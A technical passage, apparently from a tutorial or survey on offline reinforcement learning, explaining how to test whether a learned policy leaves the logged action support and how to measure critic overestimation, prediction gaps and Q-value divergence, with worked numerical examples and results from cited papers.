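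With a single-peaked behaviour policy β, this may be harmless, because the critic can interpolate between logged actions on every side of the mean. It is more serious when β has two peaks. Suppose drivers steer around an obstacle at either −0.5 or +0.5, equally often, with a standard deviation of 0.05 around each. A single Gaussian fitted to these actions has mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.50. Its log density is highest, at −0.23, for steering straight at the obstacle, and averages −0.73 over the logged actions. Under the true distribution, the log density of steering straight is about −48.

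The scale on which the researcher computes the density can also mislead. Soft actor-critic, which generated D4RL's locomotion logs, draws a number u from a Gaussian and outputs a = tanh(u), which keeps the action between −1 and 1. The log density of a is the log density of u minus log(1 − a²), and this correction grows without limit near ±1. If u has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, only 0.8% of actions are at least as extreme as ±0.99. But the log density at 0.99 is −0.50, higher than the −0.92 at 0, so the action easily passes the test. The log density of the corresponding u is −4.42, which is below the 1% cutoff of −4.24. Since an actor that maximizes an inflated critic may well end up at the limits of the action range, scoring actions before the tanh is worthwhile.

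Finally, when actions vary more in some states than in others, as in Singh and colleagues' driving example, a single cutoff for the whole log flags them at different rates. Suppose the standard deviation σ is 0.01 in half the states and 0.3 in the other half. A pooled 1% cutoff on log density is then about −2.44. It flags 2% of logged actions in the high-variance states but only about 0.05% in the low-variance ones, where an action must be 3.5 standard deviations from the mean to be flagged. With a Gaussian model, the researcher can fix this by dropping the log σ term and using the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. More flexible models need a separate cutoff for each state, which can be set, for example, using actions sampled from the model in that state.

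### Behaviour models with more than one peak

A conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) can represent several peaks. It has a hidden variable z, drawn from a standard Gaussian p(z), and a decoder network that turns z and the state into a distribution over actions, p(a|z,s). The density of an action is the average of p(a|z,s) over all values of z, which is too expensive to compute exactly. A second network, the encoder q(z|a,s), guesses which values of z could have produced the action. This gives a lower bound:

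log p(a|s) ≥ E_q[log p(a|z,s)] − KL(q(z|a,s) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is high when the decoder can reproduce the action from values of z drawn from the encoder's distribution. The second subtracts the Kullback–Leibler divergence between that distribution and the prior, so an action that needs an unusual z scores lower.

The bound falls short of the true value by the divergence between the encoder's distribution of z and the correct distribution of z given the action. Wu and colleagues point out this bias, and its size can differ between actions. An encoder that is poor on rare actions makes them look even rarer than they are. For example, a decoder might output a Gaussian with mean 0.08z and standard deviation 0.06. Averaged over z, this gives the Gaussian from the one-dimensional example, with standard deviation 0.1, and the action 0.35 has a log density of −4.74. The correct distribution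 of z for that action has mean 2.8 and variance 0.36. If the encoder, trained on few such actions, outputs the correct variance but a mean of 2.0, the first term is −3.44, the divergence from the prior is 2.19, and the bound is −5.63, which is 0.89 too low. For common actions, where the encoder is accurate, the error would be near zero.

Wu and colleagues also give a tighter bound. They draw L values of z from the encoder, average the ratio p(a,z|s)/q(z|a,s) over them and take the logarithm of the average. With L = 1 this is the ordinary bound, and it approaches the true value as L grows. They found that more draws didn't improve their agent's returns, so they used one. One draw is reasonable for training, but a researcher counting the actions that fall below a threshold has more reason to use extra draws.

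Even an exactly calculated density may be wrong, because the model may be wrong. *Constrained Policy Optimization with Explicit Behavior Density for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that traditional density estimators often fail in high dimensions, and that most neural methods in offline learning estimate the density either only implicitly or inaccurately. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* finds considerable errors in CVAE densities. The penalty it proposes jumps between zero and full strength at the edge of the support, so a small density error there can switch the penalty on or off. The fraction of actions below a threshold is sensitive in the same way, because many actions may be close to the threshold. Reporting the fraction at several thresholds, say 0.1%, 1% and 5%, would show how much it depends on the exact threshold.

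Wang, Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work in which variational autoencoders and Glow, a model that computes exact likelihoods, often gave outliers higher likelihoods than normal data. They take this as a reason to avoid likelihoods altogether.

Comparing models on held-out actions catches some of these failures. In the steering example, the two-peaked distribution gives logged actions an average log density of 0.88, against −0.73 for the single Gaussian, so the better model is easy to identify. But held-out actions come from β, so they test the model only in regions β covers. A model could fit them well and still assign too much density to regions with no data.

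To test how well a model separates actions inside the support from those outside it, researchers need a task in which they know the true support. Wang, Zhou and colleagues built one in which an agent moves along a line towards a target. They generated two logs by adding uniform noise to the best action, within ±0.05 for one and ±0.5 for the other, so the support has exact edges. Reconstruction error from a CVAE separated the two kinds of action better than two scores based on model uncertainty, but less well than a diffusion model did. They show these results as heat maps, without error rates. The task also has only one action dimension, and a model that works with one may still fail with six.

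### Distance to logged actions

Distance scores don't need a behaviour model. The simplest one measures how far the policy's action is from the nearest action logged in the states most similar to the current one. In the steering example, driving straight is roughly 0.4 to 0.5 from any logged action, so a distance score flags the action that the single Gaussian rated best. Distances can also be used directly in training. In the modified decision problem of *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Penalized Action Noise Injection* (2025), the value of an action is the average value of nearby logged actions minus the average squared distance to them.

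The researcher still has to decide how similar two states must be to count as neighbours, and how to weigh a joint angle against a speed. The neighbourhood contains only one or two actions if it is too small, and includes actions that β would never have taken in the current state if it is too large.

Raw distances also can't be compared between logs of different sizes, since any action is closer to something in a larger log. This effect is weaker in higher dimensions. If data fill a space of d dimensions evenly, the typical nearest distance is proportional to the number of records to the power −1/d. A HalfCheetah record has 17 state numbers and 6 torques, 23 in all, so a log 100 times larger would reduce the nearest distance by only about 18%. Distances therefore need the same calibration as likelihoods, with the threshold set at a high percentile of the distances for held-out logged actions.

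Distance scores are also biased toward the middle of β's action distribution. With six action dimensions and a standard deviation of 0.1 in each, two independent draws from β are typically about 0.35 apart, but the mean action is only about 0.24 from a typical draw. When each state has only a few neighbours, a policy that always plays the mean will therefore score as closer to the log than β itself.

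### Maximum mean discrepancy

Nearest-neighbour distance scores one action at a time. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two sets of actions, x₁…xₙ from the behaviour policy and y₁…yₘ from the learned one:

MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xᵢ′) − (2/nm) Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ k(yⱼ, yⱼ′).

Each sum runs over all pairs. The kernel k measures how similar two actions are, equalling 1 when they are identical and falling towards 0 as they move apart. An example is the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/2h²), where h sets the width. MMD² is low when actions from different sets are about as similar as actions from the same set.

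With unlimited samples and a suitable kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so a policy that always took the best supported action would score badly. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, who use MMD as a constraint in training, argue that with few samples it roughly compares supports, because you can't tell a distribution's shape from a small sample. In simulations, they drew samples from a one-dimensional Gaussian and compared them either with more samples from the same Gaussian or with samples from a uniform distribution over its support. With about 1 to 10 samples, the uniform distribution got a slightly lower MMD than the Gaussian got against itself. When they widened the uniform distribution, its MMD rose.

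The simulations can also be read less favourably, as the case of one sample from each side shows. The formula then reduces to 2 − 2k(x,y), which for a wide Gaussian kernel is approximately the squared distance between the two actions, divided by h². If β has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, the average squared distance is 0.02 between two draws from β, 0.0175 between a draw from β and one from a uniform distribution between −0.15 and 0.15, and 0.01 between a draw from β and the mean action. The uniform distribution scores better than β, as in the simulations, but always playing the mean scores better than both. At this sample size the score favours actions near the middle, whether or not they match the support.

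The width of the kernel matters just as much. Return to the steering example, ignore the small spread around each peak, and compute MMD² with unlimited samples for a policy that always drives straight and for one that always steers to +0.5:

| Kernel | Always 0 (never logged) | Always +0.5 (half the log) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, h² = 20 | 0.0001 | 0.012 |
| Gaussian, h = 0.1 | 1.50 | 0.50 |

The narrow kernel ranks the policies correctly, but with the wide kernel, the policy outside the support scores about 100 times better than the one inside it. A kernel much wider than the range of actions measures little more than the difference between the two averages, and the average of −0.5 and +0.5 is 0. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues tried a variance of 20, among other settings, on tasks whose actions run from −1 to 1. They also warn that kernels often measure distance poorly in high-dimensional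 spaces.

MMD doesn't remove the need for a behaviour model either. The formula needs several actions from β in the same state, but a log with continuous states usually contains only one action per state. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues therefore fit a tanh-Gaussian model to the log and sample from it. If the behaviour has two peaks, such a model may put many of its samples in the gap between them, and an action in the gap will then get a low MMD even with a well-chosen kernel.

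### Counting discrete actions

When states and actions are discrete and states recur, counting can replace density estimation. The estimated behaviour probability is n(s,a)/n(s), where n(s,a) is the number of times the log contains action a in state s and n(s) is the number of visits to s. The researcher reports how often the policy picks an action whose estimated probability is below ε.

A count of zero does not prove that β never takes an action. If the log contains 50 visits to a state and never shows a particular action, the 95% upper confidence bound on β's probability of taking that action there is still about 6%. With three visits, the bound is about 63%.

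*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) describes an algorithm with a different count-based test, which admits an action only if the pair (s,a) makes up at least a fraction b of the log. Suppose a log of a million steps visits a state 50 times and takes one action on 40 of those visits. The action's estimated conditional probability is 80%, but the pair makes up only 0.004% of the log, so a threshold of b = 0.01% would exclude it. The joint frequency measures how much data was available for training the critic on that pair, which can be small even when β was likely to take the action in that state.

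Continuous likelihood scores are conditional on the state, so they also omit how much data the log has for that state. An action can be typical of β in a state that the log barely covers, and the critic may have fitted its value poorly.

In Atari games, where states are images and rarely repeat, a classifier that predicts the logged action from the image can supply the probabilities. The classifier has to generalize between similar states, and its errors affect the result just as a Gaussian model's errors do.

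### Low scores and wrong values

None of these scores uses the critic, so a low score doesn't show that the critic is wrong about the action. Two policies could each have 8% of their actions below the threshold, but the critic could make large errors at those actions for one policy and none for the other. Yu and colleagues argue that some unlogged actions are good choices, so a method that avoids all unlogged actions will miss the good ones.

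A high score doesn't guarantee an accurate value either. Noisy rewards, as in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' gridworld, can cause overestimation at actions that the log contains, and those actions would pass a likelihood test.

The fraction of flagged actions also gives each action equal weight, though some can affect the return far more than others. If a walking robot falls after one bad torque, a policy with 0.1% of its actions outside the support may do worse than one with 10%. To find out whether the flagged actions are the ones with wrong values, a researcher has to compare the critic's predictions with the returns the policy obtains.

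## Comparing predicted value with realized return

To check a critic's predictions, researchers run the policy and compare the rewards it collects with the value the critic predicted. For a starting state s, the prediction gap is

gap(s) = Q(s,a) − (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …),

where a is the policy's action in s and r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards that follow. A positive gap means the critic predicted too much. The comparison needs a simulator, or an environment where a bad policy does no harm. Without either, researchers have to estimate the return from the log.

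### How to measure the gap

1. Choose a set of starting states, say 100.
2. In each state, let the policy pick an action, and record the critic's value for it.
3. Run the policy from the same state, beginning with the same action, and record the rewards.
4. Discount the rewards with the γ that the critic used in training, and add them up.
5. Subtract this return from the prediction, and average the differences over the starting states.
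6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for several agents trained on the same log with different random seeds, and report the spread as well as the mean.

Starting the rollout in the state where the critic made its prediction also reduces noise. Some states are worth more than others, and subtracting the realized return from the predicted value removes that variation.

The gap between predicted value and realized return varies between episodes and between training runs. If the gaps of single episodes have a standard deviation of 50, the mean of 100 episodes has a standard error of 5, and more episodes would reduce it further. But extra episodes do not reduce the differences between training runs. Five agents with gaps of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 130 have a mean gap of 40, even though four of the gaps are 25 or less. When critics may diverge, it is better to list the gap for each run, because a single diverging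 critic can dominate the mean.

### Seven critics on three Hopper logs

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues measured gaps to test whether conservative Q-learning (CQL) really underestimates the value of its policy, as their theory predicts. They compared it with a simpler version that lowers Q at the policy's actions but doesn't raise it at logged ones. They also tested ensembles of 2 to 20 networks, taking the lowest estimate in the ensemble as the prediction, and BEAR, the method of Kumar, Tucker and colleagues that constrains the policy with MMD. The gaps on D4RL's Hopper logs were:

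| Critic | medium-expert | mixed | medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | −43.20 | −10.93 | −7.48 |
| CQL, simpler version | −151.36 | −22.87 | −156.70 |
| Lowest of 2 networks | 3.71 million | 15.00 million | 26.03 trillion |
| Lowest of 4 networks | 2.93 million | 59,930 | 437.57 million |
| Lowest of 10 networks | 320,000 | 8,920 | 1.12 trillion |
| Lowest of 20 networks | 24,050 | 2,470 | 885,000 |
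| BEAR | 65.93 | 1,399.46 | 4.32 |

*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) gives a reference score of 3,234 per episode for D4RL's expert on Hopper. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so if the robot never falls, the expert earns about 3.2 per step. At a steady rate, that has a discounted value of about 320 at γ = 0.99. CQL's gap on the medium-expert log is therefore about 13% of an expert's discounted return.

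Only the two versions of CQL had negative gaps. BEAR came close on the medium log but was far off on the mixed one. The ensembles failed on every log. Taking the lowest of several estimates, as TD3 does with two, works only if at least one network's estimate is low enough. Here even the lowest of 20 estimates was thousands too high on average. Evidently, networks trained on the same log can all extrapolate upwards at the same actions.

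Larger ensembles mostly had smaller gaps, but on the medium log ten networks did far worse than four. The table gives no spread, so this may be an effect of ensemble size or just one run that diverged. The difference between −7.48 and 4.32 may not mean much for the same reason.

### Values that no policy could earn

Nobody needs a rollout to see that a prediction in the trillions is wrong. If no reward exceeds r_max, and r_max is positive, then no return can exceed

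r_max + γr_max + γ²r_max + … = r_max / (1 − γ).

With a maximum reward of 5 and γ = 0.99, any value estimate above 500 must be wrong. Similarly, if the minimum reward is −1, no true value can be below −100.

Each prediction in the table above equals the gap plus the return. Hopper returns are rarely far below zero (even the random reference policy averages −20 per episode, undiscounted), so each large gap implies a prediction of at least about the same size. To earn 26.03 trillion, the robot would need a reward of about 260 billion at every step. To earn an amount equal to BEAR's gap on the mixed log, it would need a reward of about 14 per step, more than four times the expert's average. BEAR's prediction there is therefore almost certainly impossible to achieve, and so is every ensemble's.

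The limit should come from the task's reward formula if possible. The highest reward in the log is a weaker guide, since an unlogged action might earn more. Checking the highest estimates as well as the mean helps, because the mean can stay below 500 while the critic assigns impossible values to many individual actions.

The limit is tighter in tasks with a single reward. An AntMaze agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. If the episode ends there, no true value can exceed 1, although the general formula would allow 100.

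An estimate can pass this check and still be far too high. In the worked example from the first section, the highest reward is 2 and γ = 0.9, so the limit is 20. The critic's estimate of 14 for the unlogged action passes, although the action is worth 2.

### Where the rollouts start

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues say they average their predictions over the states in the log, then subtract the policy's actual discounted return. They don't specify where the rollouts for that return began. If they began in Hopper's usual initial states, the prediction and the return concern different states and would differ even with a perfect critic.

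The resulting error could be large. Suppose the robot starts from rest and earns a reward of 1 per step for the first 50 steps, then 3 per step once it is hopping well. At γ = 0.99, the return from the start is 221, while a state in mid-hop is worth 300. If the log consists mostly of mid-hop states, a perfectly accurate critic has an apparent gap of about +79, more than BEAR's 65.93 on the medium-expert log. The bias can also be negative. A state ten steps before an unavoidable fall is worth 29 at 3 per step, so a log full of such states would make an accurate critic appear to underestimate returns.

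A mismatch in starting states can't explain gaps in the thousands, because real values on Hopper don't differ by that much. It could explain the sign of the smaller gaps, including CQL's. The comparison between the two versions of CQL is probably more reliable than either figure alone, because any mismatch would affect both, though not equally if their policies behave differently.

Where to start the rollouts depends on the purpose of the test. Rollouts from initial states test whether the critic predicts the policy's return in deployment, while rollouts from logged states test whether it is accurate on the states it was trained on. CQL's theoretical guarantee concerns logged states, so a direct test of it would start there.

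### Matching the return to what the critic predicts

A rollout produces a sequence of rewards, and several ways of combining them give a number that the critic was not trained to estimate.

The most common mistake is to compare the critic's prediction with the undiscounted return. A prediction of 1,000 for Hopper's expert is about three times the discounted return of 320, but it looks far too low against the undiscounted return of 3,234. The size of a gap also depends on γ. Kim and Oh use 0.99 for locomotion and 0.90 for the Adroit hand tasks, and a steady reward of 1 has a discounted return of 100 at 0.99 but only 10 at 0.90. To compare gaps across tasks with different γ, researchers can divide each gap by r_max/(1 − γ).

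If the training code rescales or shifts the rewards, the rollout rewards need the same change. For example, subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the value of an endless task by 100 at γ = 0.99.

Time limits matter most for rollouts that start from logged states. A full Hopper episode of 1,000 steps is long enough at γ = 0.99, because later rewards would add almost nothing. But if a researcher restores a state from step 900 and the simulator stops at step 1,000, the rollout captures only 63% of the value of a steady reward. A state worth 300 then appears to be worth 190, and an accurate critic appears to overestimate by 110. Researchers can avoid this error by switching off the limit and running until the remaining rewards are negligible. With a maximum reward of 5 per step, 619 steps are enough to keep the error below 1. Researchers should also check how the training code handled time limits.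 If it treated them as real endings, like a fall, the critic learned to predict returns that stop at the limit.

Soft actor-critic adds a further difficulty because it rewards the policy for acting randomly. Its target for the critic is

r + γ[Q(s',a') − w log π(a'|s')],

where w is the weight on randomness. The critic therefore predicts rewards plus all future bonuses, while the simulator returns only the rewards. The bonus can be positive or negative, since log densities can be. A common setting, which Kim and Oh also use, steers the policy's entropy towards −1 per action dimension, or −3 for Hopper's three torques. With w = 0.2, each future step then contributes −0.6, and a perfect critic would show a gap of about −59. A policy that acts almost uniformly at random has an entropy of about 2.1, which would give a gap of about +41.

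To correct for this, a researcher can add the same bonuses to the rollout's rewards. Kim and Oh leave the bonus out of their targets at every step except the last, because it inflates the Q-values and makes them harder to estimate. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues write CQL with the entropy term in the policy's update but not in the critic's targets, so it shouldn't distort the gaps they measure.

### Whose value the critic predicts

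The policy run in the simulator may differ from the one whose value the critic learned. BEAR's actor outputs a distribution over actions, but at test time the agent samples several actions and executes the one with the highest Q-value. The realized return should therefore be compared with the Q-value of the executed action. The average Q-value over the actor's samples would be lower and could hide an overestimate.

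Kim and Oh's CPQL creates a larger mismatch. It keeps CQL's penalty but computes its targets from several consecutive logged steps, so the targets partly reflect the rewards that the behaviour policy β collected on those steps. In the idealized case, the critic converges to the value of a mixture that follows β with probability λ and the learned policy π otherwise. Suppose β earns 1 per step, π earns 2, and λ = 0.5. At γ = 0.99, running π yields 200, while a critic that estimates the mixture's value without error predicts about 150. The gap of −50 comes entirely from the difference between the mixture and π.

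The one-step methods from the earlier experiments have the same property, because their critics predict the value of β while the agent runs an improved policy. If the improvement works, their gaps should be negative.

### Errors that cancel

The mean gap can be zero even when the errors are large, for example when a critic's predictions are 200 too high in half the states and 200 too low in the rest. The mean absolute gap or the full distribution of gaps is therefore also worth reporting.

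Cancellation between actions is harder to spot. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues, 2021) points out that maximization bias remains even when the critic's errors average zero at every action. Suppose ten actions are all worth 100 and the critic's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 20. The ten estimates will average about 100, but the highest will average about 131. The bias grows with the spread of the errors, which is likely to be much wider for unlogged actions. A test of the critic on logged or randomly chosen actions could therefore miss the overestimation entirely.

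Taking the lowest estimate from an ensemble biases the predicted value downward, which can hide overestimation. With the same standard deviation of 20 and independent errors, the lowest of two estimates is about 11 below their average, and the lowest of 20 is about 37 below. A gap near zero could therefore mean that 20 networks overestimate by 37 on average. Methods also differ in how they combine the estimates. BEAR's targets mix the lowest and highest, and in its Walker2d experiments the average worked better than the minimum for updating the policy. Reporting the average over networks alongside a gap makes the gap easier to interpret.

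Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, used a measure in which errors can't cancel. They ran each policy for 100 episodes on Atari games and averaged

max(Q − G, 0)²,

where G is the discounted return. Squaring gives large errors more weight, and underestimates count as zero. They compared Double DQN with behaviour value estimation (BVE), a one-step method. They also tested both with a ranking penalty, which pushes the values of other actions below those of logged actions from successful episodes.

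Double DQN's median overestimation across nine games was severe, and it grew as the log got smaller. The ranking penalty reduced the errors, but they remained very large on the smallest logs. Both versions of BVE had far smaller errors at every log size. Gulcehre and colleagues conclude that extrapolation, rather than ordinary maximization bias, causes most of the problem, since Double DQN is designed to reduce maximization bias. That is plausible, though Double DQN doesn't remove this bias completely.

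The measure somewhat favours BVE because BVE, as a one-step method, should underestimate the value of its improved policy, and underestimates add nothing to the error. When returns are random, even a perfect critic has a nonzero error. For example, its error is 50 if single returns vary symmetrically around the true value with a standard deviation of 10. Averaging the returns of several rollouts from the same state before the comparison would reduce this error.

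Lower overestimation didn't always mean better play. BVE and Double DQN had similar median scores on the full logs, and BVE did better only on smaller logs.

### Negative gaps

A negative gap is reassuring in that the policy earned more than the critic predicted. But a critic that outputs −1,000 for every action also has a negative gap, and it is useless for choosing between them. Fakoor and colleagues note that adding the same amount to every action's value in a state leaves the choice of action unchanged. A critic whose values are all 50 too low can therefore still rank the actions correctly, and a gap of zero doesn't guarantee a correct ranking.

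CQL's caution, too, applies only to an average. If the critic can represent any function exactly, each CQL update sets

Q(s,a) = target − α[π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1],

where α is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the episode ends after this step, two actions are both worth 10, β chooses them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, π chooses them equally often, and α = 1. CQL values the common action at 10.375 and the rare one at 8.5. The policy's average is 9.44, safely below 10, although the critic overestimates the common action.

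The simpler version leaves out the −1 in the brackets, which gives 9.375 and 7.5. Both actions are now valued below the truth, but the average drops by another 1. In a task that never ends, an extra α at every step adds up to α/(1 − γ), which is 100 here. This is why Kumar, Zhou and colleagues expected the simpler version to be more pessimistic, and it was on all three Hopper logs.

A negative gap may not come from deliberate caution. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues plotted Q minus the Monte Carlo return during training for BEAR and BCQ on medium-quality logs. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the two gaps were similar, with BEAR's slightly lower. On Walker2d, BCQ's gap kept drifting downwards. The cause may be BCQ's targets, which combine the lowest and highest estimates of several networks. Bootstrapping can accumulate small downward errors as well as upward ones. A gap that keeps falling is a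 sign of instability, and a researcher who checks only for positive gaps would miss it.

Values that are too low can also do harm. Kim and Oh trained agents with CQL and then fine-tuned them online with soft actor-critic. Performance dropped at the start of fine-tuning, and the drop was worse for larger α. One possible reason is that the critic had undervalued good actions from the first phase, so mediocre new actions looked better once the agent tried them. Kim and Oh's own method, which they argue reduces this excess pessimism, avoided the drop, and its D4RL scores varied less with α than CQL's did. But scores alone don't measure how close the critic's values are to the policy's actual return.

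### Resetting the simulator to test single actions

The gap at a starting state measures the error only for the action that the policy takes there. To measure it for any other action, a researcher can reset the simulator to a logged state, force that action, and let the policy continue from the next step. The discounted return is then a direct estimate of what Q(s,a) should be. Both Fujimoto et al. and Brandfonbrener et al. started their rollouts from logged state-action pairs this way.

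The most informative comparison is between the policy's action and the logged action in the same state. Suppose the critic gives the policy's action 120 and the logged one 100:

| | Predicted | Return in case A | Return in case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's action | 120 | 60 | 70 |
| Logged action | 100 | 90 | 50 |

In case A, the critic ranks the policy's action above the other one, although its true value is 30 lower. In case B, the critic overestimates both actions by 50, so it estimates the difference between them correctly. The gap between predicted value and realized return at the policy's action is 60 in case A and 50 in case B, so it hardly distinguishes the two cases.

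The same rollouts can help show whether out-of-support actions cause the overestimation. The researcher groups the policy's actions by whether they passed the likelihood test and compares the average gap between predicted value and realized return in each group. If the gap is much larger for actions that failed the test, extrapolation beyond the support is a likely cause. If the gaps are similar, the critic's errors probably have another source, such as noisy rewards or errors carried back from value estimates at later steps.

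Resets are possible only if the log contains the simulator's full state. For a simulated robot, joint positions and velocities are usually enough, but an Atari screen image doesn't determine the state of the game. If the policy and the simulator are both deterministic, one rollout per action is enough, so testing two actions in each of 100 states for 619 steps takes about 124,000 simulator steps. Using ten rollouts per action to average out randomness raises the total to about 1.24 million steps, more than most D4RL logs contain.

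Where resets are impossible, an ordinary rollout can still locate much of the error. At each step t, the researcher computes

δₜ = Q(sₜ,aₜ) − rₜ − γQ(sₜ₊₁,aₜ₊₁),

taking the last term as zero once the episode has ended. Added up with weights γᵗ, the intermediate Q-values cancel and leave exactly the prediction gap. This is a single-rollout version of Jiang and Xie's identity.

If most of the sum comes from flagged actions, they are probably the source of the gap. This attribution is approximate because each δ compares one estimate with the next. If the critic undervalues the next state, δ is positive even when the current estimate is correct. In a random environment, a single δ also includes luck. A reset removes the dependence on the next estimate by comparing the current one with rewards alone, and repeated rollouts reduce the effect of luck.

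## Reading Q-values during training

Rollouts and simulator resets measure how wrong a critic is, but they require an environment in which to run the policy. Q-values are available for any logged dataset because the training code already computes them. Plotting them during training takes almost no extra work and can reveal a failing critic early.

### What to plot

The most useful plot shows the mean Q of the logged actions and the mean Q of the policy's actions, both computed every few thousand updates on the same fixed sample of logged states. The policy's curve should be somewhat higher, since the policy is trained to choose actions with high Q. If the gap is still widening late in training, something is probably wrong, because the logged data haven't changed.

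As with prediction gaps, each training run needs its own pair of curves. A logarithmic scale helps when values span many orders of magnitude, but it can't show negative numbers. If a critic's values fall far below zero, they won't appear on the plot unless the researcher plots size and sign separately.

Suppose the policy's true value is 300 and the highest possible value is 500. These invented readings of the mean Q show four patterns:

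| Pattern | 200,000 updates | 400,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable bias | 380 | 390 | 391 | 391 |
| Slow drift | 320 | 345 | 370 | 395 |
| Upward divergence | 400 | 3,200 | 10,800 | 25,600 |
| Downward divergence | −400 | −3,200 | −10,800 | −25,600 |

Slow drift is the hardest pattern to interpret. The values may be rising because the policy is improving, the estimates are still converging, or a small error is accumulating. At γ = 0.99, an estimate that starts at zero needs about 100 backups to get 63% of the way to its final level, so a long rise early in training is normal. The changes between readings are more informative than the readings themselves. If the changes shrink steadily, the curve will probably settle, and if they grow, it is diverging. In the drift row they are all 25, so further training is needed to see whether the curve will settle or diverge.

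### The feedback loop behind divergence

Values can grow without limit even when every reward is small. To see how, take a logged pair x = (s,a) and the pair that follows it, x* = (s',a'), where a' is the policy's action and the log has no record of x*. Training never corrects Q(x*) directly, but both values come from the same network, so an update at x also changes Q(x*). Suppose that raising Q(x) by 1 raises Q(x*) by κ, and that Q(x) is currently below its target by an amount u. One sweep of training then does the following:

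1. It raises Q(x) by u, to meet the target.
2. The same update raises Q(x*) by κu.
3. The target, r + γQ(x*), therefore rises by γκu.

Q(x) is now below its target by γκu instead of u, so each sweep multiplies the error by γκ. At γ = 0.99, the outcome depends on very small differences in κ:

| κ | γκ | An error of 1 after 100 sweeps | A new error of 1 in every sweep adds up to |
|---|---|---|---|
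| 0.9 | 0.891 | 0.00001 | 9 |
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.37 | 100 |
| 1.005 | 0.995 | 0.60 | 198 |
| 1.02 | 1.010 | 2.7 | no limit |
| 1.05 | 1.040 | 48 | no limit |

The threshold is κ = 1/γ, or about 1.01 at γ = 0.99. Below it, any single error fades, though repeated errors can still accumulate to many times their size. The factor of 100 at κ = 1 is the 1/(1−γ) limit on accumulated error from the first section. Above the threshold, each increase in the estimate raises the target by a larger amount, so the gap between them keeps growing. A lower discount factor raises the threshold. At γ = 0.9 it is 1.11, so κ = 1.05 does not cause divergence.

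Q-values can diverge even without noise or a shortage of data, as a critic with a single parameter w shows. Suppose it values x at w and x* at 2w, and all rewards are zero. The correct values are then zero, and the critic represents them exactly when w = 0. But κ is 2, so at γ = 0.99 any nonzero starting w nearly doubles with each sweep. The 1996 divergence result mentioned in the first section concerns critics of this general kind.

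Enlarging the critic network does not reliably help. Jiang and Xie explain that the usual guarantees for repeated fitting require the set of functions the critic can represent to contain every backup of every function in the set. Enlarging the set adds functions whose backups it must also contain, so a larger set can violate the condition more badly than a smaller one.

The loop can push Q-values up or down, depending on the sign of the first error. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues plotted Q-values for BEAR and BCQ in three environments with medium-quality logs. BCQ's values were less stable than BEAR's, and on Walker2d they kept falling, so the downward drift in its prediction gap is visible without any rollouts. The researchers describe this as divergence in the negative direction. It could also be a small downward error still accumulating towards its limit, in which case the fall would eventually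 slow.

Q-values probably diverge upward more often than downward, because an unconstrained policy stops choosing an action whose value collapses, which interrupts the feedback loop. BCQ chooses only among candidates similar to the logged actions, so it has fewer alternatives if all their values fall together.

### Measuring the loop in a real network

In a real critic, every update affects the values of many pairs at once, so a single κ is not enough. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, replace it with a matrix. They start from the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly an update at one input changes the network's output at another:

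k(x, x') = ∇Q(x) · ∇Q(x'),

where ∇Q(x) is the gradient of Q(x) with respect to the network's weights. For a single record, κ is k(x*,x)/k(x,x). For a log of M records, let G(X,X) be the M × M matrix of kernel values between logged pairs, and G(X*,X) the matrix of values between the policy's next pairs and the logged pairs. If u is the vector of differences between estimates and targets, a small gradient step with learning rate η changes it to

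(I + ηA)u, where A = γG(X*,X) − G(X,X).

Yue and colleagues call the largest eigenvalue of A the self-excite eigenvalue measure (SEEM). Some pattern of errors grows with every step if SEEM is positive, while errors shrink if it is negative. For a single record, SEEM is positive exactly when γκ > 1.

A critic that is linear in the action, Q = b + wa, can be worked out by hand. Its kernel is k(a,a') = 1 + aa'. If the log contains only the action 0.5 and the policy always picks 1, the upper limit of the range, then k(x,x) = 1.25 and k(x*,x) = 1.5, which gives κ = 1.2. At γ = 0.99, A is the single number 0.99 × 1.5 − 1.25 = 0.235, so the values diverge. If the log also contains a second record with the action −0.5, and the policy still picks 1 after both, A becomes a 2 × 2 matrix with eigenvalues −0.02 and −0.5, and the values converge. The second record constrains the slope w. In this way, a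 log with more varied actions can stabilize a critic even if it still lacks the policy's own action.

The example also suggests why κ tends to exceed 1 at extreme actions. Far from its data, a ReLU network behaves like a linear function, so a small change in output near the data becomes a large change far away. Yue and colleagues computed the kernel for a two-layer network with two inputs and found that changing the output at (0.1, 0.2) changed the output at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much. D4RL's actions stay between −1 and 1, so none is that far out, but κ only has to exceed 1.01 for the values to diverge. In Yue and colleagues' D4RL runs, the policy's actions moved to the limits of the action range when the values diverged.

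The measure was tested on TD3 critics trained on D4RL with different discount factors. It rose with γ, as the formula implies, and the runs where it was positive were the ones whose Q-value estimates eventually passed one million. Within a run, Q-values stayed stable until the measure rose to a large positive value.

The paper presents this as early prediction, but it also describes the surge in the measure as always in sync with the inflation of the values, so it is unclear how much warning the measure gives. The measure also takes much more computation than a Q-curve. For a log of a million records, A would have a trillion entries, so a researcher has to use a sample.

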